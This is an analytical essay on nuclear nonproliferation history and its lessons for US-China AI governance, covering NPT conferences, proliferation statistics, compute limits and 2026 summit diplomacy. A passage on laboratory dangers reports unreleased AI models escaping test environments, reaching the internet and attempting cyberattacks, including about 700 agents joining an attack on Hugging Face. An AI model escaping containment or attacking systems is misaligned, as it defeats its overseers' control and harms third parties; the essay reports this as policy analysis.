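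Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as the two before it had, and that future conferences should avoid concentrating on such issues. Viet said that more than one section of the text had caused difficulties. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, likewise finds disagreements over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The two views are compatible. The president had already stripped the draft of most of its contents, so Iran may have been the one dispute he couldn't leave out.

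Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", but the Russian government seemed less troubled. Its foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document at the NPT conference a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). In Chernenko's interview *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (2026), Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, blamed American and Israeli actions, among other disputes.

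At each of the three failed conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, at least one of the treaty's original sponsors helped prevent agreement. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. British officials had imagined non-nuclear states using these conferences to threaten the nuclear powers, but the nuclear powers have used the veto at least as much. In 1985, by contrast, American and Soviet diplomats met beforehand to harmonize their positions. The three failures are therefore better evidence that the sponsors no longer work together than that other members have lost patience with the exemption.

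The members of the ban treaty held their own first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with a South African diplomat presiding. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed to create a system for helping victims of nuclear weapons, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they had not settled its long-term funding. The declaration denounced "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Agreement was easier because none of the nuclear powers was a member. Libby Flatoff told the delegates in the Arms Control Association's statement, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), that their treaty had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm.

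## Whether joint enforcement slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970" there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). Later in the same news conference he raised the figure to as many as 25 during the 1970s, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). There were six nuclear powers by 1970, counting Israel's undeclared bomb, and seven by 1975, counting India's explosion; there are nine now.

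The usual evidence that efforts against proliferation worked is that fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than forecasters predicted. This is good evidence only if the predictions were reasonable estimates of how many states would have acquired them without those efforts.

### What American officials expected

Kennedy relied on a secret study that McNamara had given him a month earlier. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces its estimates. McNamara expected eight new nuclear states by 1973:

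| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built a bomb in secret by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
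| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Australia | Unclear | Low | Never built one |
| South Africa | Not in the table | Not in the table | Built six in the 1980s and gave them up |

Of the eight countries in McNamara's table, two had the bomb by 1973, two got it later and four never did. Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs but were not in the table.

McNamara was better at judging whether countries could build nuclear weapons than at predicting which of them would. He thought Canada could test a bomb within one or two years, sooner than any country except China, but rated its motivation as very low. A forecast that counts capable countries regardless of motivation will always look alarming. Kennedy also had a reason to choose a frightening number, because he was arguing for a test ban.

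In January 1966, two and a half years before the NPT opened for signature, American intelligence analysts expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely to want the bomb over the following decade, and thought all three would need substantial outside help. India, Pakistan and South Africa eventually built one. Judged by this forecast, the bomb spread about as fast as expected.

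The 1966 estimate is also an imperfect baseline, because the analysts took superpower policy into account when they wrote it. They warned that the proliferation problem might get worse because Washington and Moscow "may not be prepared to give nonproliferation priority" over other aims. They also thought the superpowers might restrain countries such as India or Israel by cutting off economic and military aid. There is no sign that the two governments ever tried this together.

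In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the American agencies' long-range estimates, concluded that the outlook had improved mainly because governments in the developing world had weaker incentives to build the bomb than analysts once thought. It also found that the costs of a weapons programme had risen over the previous decade and the expected gains had fallen. Lavoy attributes that change partly to the declining appeal of nuclear power and partly to the joint leadership of the two superpowers and other suppliers. On the council's account, some of the countries that Kennedy worried about were never going to build a bomb, so nobody should be credited with stopping them.

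A better starting point is the list of countries that showed some interest in nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. Of the 21 that stopped short, 14 did so before launching a programme and 7 afterwards. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, which shows how hard it can be to tell a weapons programme from a government keeping its options open. Whatever restrained these countries therefore usually took effect early, when governments were still deciding and left the fewest records.

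### Members and outsiders

Countries inside the NPT have sought nuclear weapons less often than countries outside it. This alone is weak evidence that the treaty restrained its members, because a government with no interest in nuclear weapons had no reason to stay out. Imagine 100 countries, 10 of which will try to build a bomb whatever they sign. If 2 of those 10 join the treaty, along with 78 of the others, then 2 of the 80 members (2.5 percent) and 8 of the 20 non-members (40 percent) have weapons programmes. Members look 16 times less likely to seek the bomb, even though the treaty has not changed any country's behaviour.

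In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu try to correct for this. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its other characteristics, then paired otherwise similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, countries outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

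Matching is much better than the raw comparison, but it works only on what researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb tries to look like one that doesn't, so the method may pair the two. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. That is reassuring about most hidden factors, but less so about the desire for a bomb, which could easily have a large effect on both joining the treaty and building weapons. Of the 13 statistical studies of the treaty they surveyed, six found that it was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

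A treaty can also restrain a country that joined willingly. CSIS describes a case in which a government signs because it has no interest in the bomb, and a later government wants the bomb but finds that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. If this happened often, the treaty affected even countries that gave up nothing when they joined.

Comparing treaty members with outsiders can also understate the effect of superpower pressure, and this error matters more for judging the superpowers. Suppose that with no treaty and no pressure, 20 of every 100 similar countries would seek the bomb. The superpowers then put pressure on everyone, and the number falls to 8 in 100 among outsiders and 2 in 100 among treaty members. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a difference of 6, but the true reduction is 18 among members and 12 among outsiders. The comparison misses part of what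 the superpowers achieved because it treats the outsiders' behaviour under pressure as normal. South Africa, for example, had not signed the NPT in 1977 but still came under pressure over its test site.

Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* provides some evidence that countries outside the nonproliferation regime were treated more harshly. Kaplow scored countries by how many of the regime's agreements they had joined and how demanding those agreements were. Among countries that sought nuclear weapons, those with low scores were more likely to face economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear plants. Countries that joined willingly make the treaty look more effective than it was, while coercion of outsiders makes it look less effective, and nobody knows which error is larger.

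### Threats that nobody had to carry out

The poor record of sanctions against nuclear programmes may be misleading, because it leaves out governments that were deterred by the threat of sanctions. In a hypothetical group of ten governments tempted to build nuclear weapons, eight depend on American trade and aid, expect to lose both, and never start. The other two have little to lose, so they start and carry on despite sanctions. Sanctions fail both times Washington imposes them, even though the threat stopped eight of the ten governments.

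*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries dependent on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. In Miller's account, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, and the governments that went ahead despite the threat were insulated and inward-looking. Miller analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, assembled a data set of American sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

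"A couple" is a low count. By the dates Kaplow uses, Iran, North Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia started or restarted programmes in the 1980s, and Syria followed in 2001. But none of the five was an American ally, so the longer list still supports Miller's argument.

It is harder to show that the threat of sanctions was the reason. Countries that depended on American trade and aid often had American protection as well, which reduced their need for a bomb. Leaders who wanted foreign trade and investment may also have disliked expensive secret weapons programmes for reasons unrelated to sanctions. The timing supports Miller's argument, because American alliances were already decades old by the late 1970s and the sanctions laws were new. But the exporters' guidelines were also new, and India's test had recently alarmed other governments. Any of these could explain a drop in new programmes after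 about 1977.

### The regime's track record

Kaplow argued in earlier work that governments comply with the NPT when they expect others to. To test this, Kaplow used data from 1968 to 2010 on NPT members other than the five recognized nuclear powers, and estimated the odds that each country had a weapons programme in a given year. The main variable was the three-year change in the number of members with a weapons programme.

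Kaplow finds that when there is one more violator than three years earlier, the odds that any given member has a nuclear weapons programme roughly double. The result holds after controlling for wealth, armed conflict, nuclear-armed rivals, alliances and type of government. It appears only once about a quarter of members have accepted full inspections, which makes sense because a clean record is weak evidence of compliance without inspections. Violations were also less common when more members accepted full inspections.

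There are two reasons to be cautious about this link. When a country starts a programme, Kaplow's measure adds it to that year's total, so the definition may itself create some of the link. The total also includes programmes that were secret at the time, such as Iraq's, to which other governments could hardly have reacted.

Japan is more direct evidence. An official defence study of 1994–95 concluded that nuclear weapons would not serve Japan's interests, and listed the possible breakdown of the nonproliferation regime among the drawbacks. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) also uses Japan to illustrate the argument. A government that worries about damaging the regime evidently thinks it works well enough to be worth keeping.

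In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) finds that most of the causes scholars have proposed do not explain the existing pattern of proliferation well, and that even fewer help to predict it. This is not surprising, because only 17 countries have ever launched a programme, and a change in how researchers date one or two of those programmes can change a result. Kaplow (2024) argues that the causes of proliferation have also changed over time. If so, an average over forty or fifty years may not describe any part of the period well.

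### Guarantees, technology and domestic politics

Security guarantees are the most obvious rival explanation, but the statistics seem to count against it. In Kaplow's data, an NPT member with a defence pact with a nuclear power had at least ten times the odds of running a weapons programme as a member without one, other things being equal. Alliances probably didn't cause this; more likely, nuclear powers promise to defend countries that are in danger, and those countries are also the most interested in the bomb. Kaplow tries to control for danger, but statistics on past wars and rivalries measure it only crudely.

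Even where an alliance did restrain a country, it is unclear which part of it mattered. In the forum with Maddux and Macdonald, the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American promise of defence and how much from the troops who backed it up. Lanoszka's work suggests that the troops mattered more. Either way, the restraint came from the United States and not from any understanding with Moscow.

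Technical difficulty explains why some of the poorer countries did not build nuclear weapons. McNamara estimated that Egypt and Brazil were more than ten years away from a first test. It does not explain why Canada, Sweden, West Germany and Japan did not build them. American analysts were also wrong in 1966 to think that South Africa could not build them without a lot of help.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or get nuclear weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring and give outsiders something to threaten, as American-fuelled reactors did in South Korea. Kaplow, by contrast, finds more weapons programmes among countries that received more IAEA help with fuel production and related processes. The findings are compatible because this work is closer to bomb-making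 than running a power station is, and a government that wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help with it.

Domestic politics probably mattered as well. In Kaplow's data, each step towards democracy on a 21-point scale lowers the odds of a weapons programme by about two fifths. A change of government explains Australia's decision well, but domestic politics explains South Korea and Taiwan poorly, because the same governments that had started weapons work there gave it up under threat.

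### How much credit belongs to the two powers together

The United States applied most of the pressure that visibly stopped weapons programmes, as in South Korea and Taiwan. Moscow already controlled its European allies before it began to cooperate. McNamara's 1963 table lists "USSR prohibits" instead of dates for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland.

Joint action can more plausibly be credited with the treaty. A text that only Washington supported would have been little use to Sweden or India and would have meant nothing in Eastern Europe. If Fuhrmann and Lupu are even roughly right about its effect, the treaty is the most valuable thing the two governments did together. The effect may have been smaller during the Cold War than later. An article republished by the history website Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", and in 1995 only 55 percent of members had a full-scope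 safeguards agreement in force.

The hardest part to assess is what each superpower refrained from doing. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons, according to Lavoy, and Moscow refused, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. But Nasser also asked China, which refused too, even though it had no understanding with Washington and was denouncing superpower collusion at the time. Evidently, a nuclear power did not need an agreement with its rival to refuse to give away a bomb.

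Three explanations of the slow spread lead to different expectations:

| What did most of the work | Where restraint should be strongest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Countries that depended on the United States, especially after the mid-1970s | Miller's statistics, South Korea and Taiwan |
| The treaty | Members, compared with equally dependent outsiders | Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched pairs |
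| Joint action | Countries that could otherwise have turned from one superpower to the other | A few cases, with mixed results |

The mixed results make it hard to give joint action most of the credit. Romania got plutonium equipment from the West, and India and Argentina bought Soviet heavy water. Neither superpower gave another country a bomb, but a country that could turn from one to the other still had considerable freedom to act.

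If stopping proliferation required both superpowers, it should have become harder after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Yet Kaplow points out that the 1990s were the only decade of the nuclear age in which no new country launched a weapons programme. This fits Gibbons's view that the regime rests on American dominance. The roundtable on her book, by Amadae, Miller and colleagues, records her warning that the regime could collapse if that dominance declines. Coe and Vaynman reasonably reply that after the Soviet collapse, Washington no longer had to fear that Moscow would exploit its restraint, so it could do alone what had previously required both superpowers. Several regional conflicts had also just ended, which reduced the demand for bombs.

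A better test would need data on how much each country depended on Moscow as well as Washington, and on the threats each superpower made. Nobody seems to have assembled such data. If joint action mattered in its own right, countries that could play one superpower off against the other should have become more cautious from the mid-1960s, and less cautious wherever the superpowers stopped coordinating, as they did over Pakistan in the 1980s. Soviet records of refused requests would help even more, because they could show why Moscow refused. If a Soviet official had advised against helping Egypt because the Americans would then arm West Germany, that would be strong evidence for collusion, whereas advice based simply on Nasser's unreliability would suggest that Moscow would have refused anyway.

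## Whether two leading AI powers could do the same

Companies in the United States and China do most of the work on the most advanced AI. The two countries form an AI duopoly, meaning they lead in the technology and could jointly restrict everyone else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

The proposals in this literature differ on whether the two leading AI powers would also restrict themselves. The Cold War provides direct evidence only about arrangements without such self-restriction, because the superpowers kept building nuclear weapons while they stopped others from doing so.

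### An exemption, a mutual halt or a supply club

Two leading AI powers could restrict others while exempting themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the NPT. In May 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to describing such an arrangement. He said the two countries would agree on practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). His remark implied no limit on what American and Chinese companies could build.

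*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is partly a proposal of this kind too. As Hatz summarizes it, the United States would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors and strengthen its own competitiveness. The two leading powers would not agree to any limits, but each could attack the other's AI infrastructure, which might deter both from trying to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task). The NPT applied even to countries such as Sweden and Japan, whereas this strategy's nonproliferation measures target rogue actors. Other governments would therefore face far fewer demands, but they would also be free to catch up.

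Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the leaders to stop as well. Under their draft of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

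| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This limit is strict enough that neither country could train a new model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or the American gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including these two, which anyone can download. The limits would be the same for everyone, but at first only the United States and China could change them, as the only members of the agreement's governing council.

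The closest nuclear precedent for a mutual halt is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international organization a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance.

In a supply club, a group of states withholds chips from countries that stay outside. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a club whose members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and deny essential inputs to non-members. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. That is an awkward precedent, because India used a reactor it had acquired for peaceful use to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would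 also have one bloc deny supplies to states outside it. If China stayed out, such a club would restrict one of the two leading AI powers, whereas the nuclear exporters' group included both superpowers from the start.

### Chips compared with bomb material

The conditions that helped Washington and Moscow apply only partly to AI:

| Condition | The bomb | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of specialized chips |
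| Visibility | Good at declared plants, poor at secret ones | Good for very large groups of chips, poor for software |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone can copy a model released openly |
| Other suppliers | France and West Germany, among others | Few for chips, more for models |
| Dependent clients | Relied on troops, loans, reactors and fuel | Rely on chips and access to models |
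| Shared fear | More nuclear states, especially West Germany for Moscow | Attacks by groups outside any government |

Chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material. Scher and colleagues point out that they are expensive, specialized and made by a concentrated supply chain. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, then after five years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce an ability that once took 32 times as much computing.

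The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and uses interviews and whistleblowers to reveal violations. The NPT has no such rule. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to control nuclear research by urging his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Grace, another of the researchers Hatz reviews, finds that he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

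Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is digital and hard to detect. How hard depends on the scale. The draft requires any group of more than 16 H100s, a common American AI chip, to be in a monitored building. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed at low precision, secret training would take roughly this long:

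| Hidden chips | Cost | Size of training run | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 10²⁴ (the limit) | 2 years |
| 160 | $5 million | 10²⁴ (the limit) | 10 weeks |
| 16,000 | $500 million | 10²⁶ (100 times the limit) | 10 weeks |

Inspectors could easily miss 160 chips, and would have less time to find them than the three months the IAEA allows for detecting a diversion of plutonium in used fuel. Missing them would be less serious because models trained at that scale are already public. A training run a hundred times larger would need half a billion dollars' worth of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which intelligence agencies could look for.

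An AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb. It consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run it. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and the US government encourages American companies to release open models too. People who download the weights can modify the model without the developer's knowledge. In this respect, open release resembles the Soviet training of Chinese scientists more than the sale of reactor fuel.

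Closed models give the supplier more control, because customers use them remotely. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to restrict foreign access to its models Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users. A country that relies on a foreign closed model can lose access overnight, whereas a country cut off from reactor fuel can keep running its reactor until the next refuelling.

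Suppliers have less leverage when customers can go elsewhere, and China is offering an alternative. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes Beijing courting other countries with open models. This resembles the competition to supply India in the 1950s more than the London exporters' meetings of 1975.

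Chips are different because Washington controls much of the supply and uses that control against Beijing. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says China has ordered few of the best American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own. He thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If China catches up, any restriction on chips will need its agreement.

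Controlling AI would be easier than controlling the bomb in one respect, because few countries are close to the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't stop others, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, two enforcers can coerce only a few determined states, but for now they may not need to coerce more than that.

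Moscow feared a West German bomb, but no third country's AI alarms Washington and Beijing in the same way. Fudan University, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists three risks that the two governments considered discussing at their May talks: failures or loss of control of advanced models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large-scale attacks by non-state actors using open models. No government would defend such attackers, so they are even easier to agree about than South Africa was. But keeping models from them would probably require limits on open release, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat pressure for such limits as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

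Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI without some shared idea of what "AI stability" means. The Soviet Union was still well behind the United States in missiles when the two agreed on Article I of the treaty, though, so mutual vulnerability did not require equality.

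Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. The NPT put no such limit on the Soviet Union, which remained free to build missiles until it caught up with the United States. The weaker of two rivals can therefore accept an exemption from limits more easily than a freeze that preserves the other's lead.

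### The danger in the leaders' own laboratories

The superpowers' nuclear arsenals were dangerous mainly because someone might use them, deliberately or by mistake, but AI models can cause harm while their developers are still testing them. Goldstein and Salib describe incidents in which powerful unreleased models escaped AI companies' test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

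If this is the main danger, an exemption protects the programmes that most need restricting. Scher and colleagues take the argument furthest. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction, and on that view it hardly matters whether an American, Chinese or French company builds it.

Supporters of a narrower arrangement can reply that the two powers may restrain themselves without promising each other anything. MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would test and control its own models for its own reasons, and the two would exchange methods. They point to 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Parallel action resembles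 the policing account of the Cold War, in which each superpower restrained its allies because it wanted to.

The case for parallel restraint is less convincing when the two powers are racing. In a model that Hatz summarizes, Stafford and colleagues find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A government confident in its own tests may therefore speed up.

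Another reply is that the leaders need advanced models to defend themselves. Bessent says that a continued American lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Some evidence suggests that the technology helps defenders. Anthropic's Mythos found previously unknown software flaws, and the company let organizations use it to strengthen their systems before others could exploit such flaws. By July 2026 about 150 organizations in 15 countries were taking part, none of them Chinese. But Anthropic had announced in April that it would not release Mythos publicly, so Mythos is also an example of a leader's own model being dangerous.

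A lead might also give a country time to make its models safe. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts this because, despite heavy security, Soviet spies got the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. Ord expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, which would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for safety work at the end.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would restrain the leading AI powers even without a treaty. That threat might deter a government from deliberately seeking dominance, but it would do much less to prevent a company from losing control of a model by accident.

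The argument against an exemption is strong if the main risk is loss of control, but much weaker if it is misuse by others. A halt by the leaders alone would still not be enough, so Scher and colleagues combine it with export controls and sanctions on everyone else.

An agreement binding the leaders themselves would also be much harder to negotiate. Unlike Article I of the NPT, the proposed halt would need inspectors in both countries, and at least at first they would need continuing physical access to chips. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also reviews, suggests that this is difficult because helping a rival with complex technology can expose sensitive information and so requires a high degree of trust.

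The halt would need to succeed more completely than the nuclear regime did. The NPT survived even though several countries stayed outside it and built bombs. But if a single superintelligence could be catastrophic, one determined holdout could defeat the purpose of the halt, so the draft allows the coalition to use some form of force to disrupt such a project if pressure fails.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

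The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. A 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva stalled partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026, and officials held a first dialogue around the time of the leaders' summit in Washington in September.

According to the White House account in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. However, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count or what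 each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

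Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

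None of these commitments restricts a third country, or even the non-state actors that Bessent mentioned in May. The military pledge covers only the two countries' own conduct, so it is closer to a very limited form of mutual restraint than to an exemption. The two countries could in principle use the incident channel to warn each other about someone else, as Brezhnev warned Washington about the Kalahari in 1977. But Washington already had the means to put pressure on South Africa then, and a reason to use them.

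The same leaders were more willing to restrict other countries' access to nuclear weapons. In September Trump and Xi agreed that Iran could never have one. In Shenzhen they and President Vladimir Putin of Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration. The declaration does not mention AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The dispute over AI chips is unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

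### Objections from other countries and from critics of the analogy

Other governments have no joint AI restriction to reject yet, but the Shenzhen summit revived an old complaint that big powers impose their will on smaller ones. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin raised new questions among American allies. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." He was talking about the declaration's criticism of international courts, not about AI. France and China said much the same about the superpowers in the 1960s, and the complaint is now made about China too.

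Washington and Beijing also support different institutions for governing AI, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the same nonproliferation treaty. China has proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, while participants in a G7 meeting discussed an American-led coalition to shape the rules.

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn, in Hatz's account, that a club of technologically advanced states could widen global inequality, a criticism familiar from the nuclear regime. The problem could be worse for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. In Verdier's model, giving up the bomb costs a state z − c, the influence it forgoes minus what it saves. Giving up advanced AI also costs it the economic benefit, b, so the total is

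z + b − c

If z and c are both 4, a country loses nothing by giving up the bomb. If b is 10, a country loses 10 by giving up advanced AI, even if it has no serious rival. Mexico and Sweden could renounce the bomb and still have nuclear power, but separating the useful part of advanced AI from the dangerous part would be much harder.

The proposals try to reduce this burden. Scher and colleagues propose letting countries keep using existing models and offering members access to AI infrastructure, and O'Keefe proposes sharing the benefits. Such promises may have less effect than they suggest, since the similar promise in Article IV of the NPT changed little in American practice.

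Critics of the nuclear analogy add that private companies do much of the AI research, that the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. This is a reasonable defence of studying the nuclear case, but it does little to show that any of the proposals would work.

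Disagreement about the risks of AI may be the most important difference from the Cold War case. By the 1960s both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs and knew what a nuclear war would do. The American position on AI is much less settled. Roytburg described Trump as publicly rejecting AI guardrails in September 2026, and in November Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.
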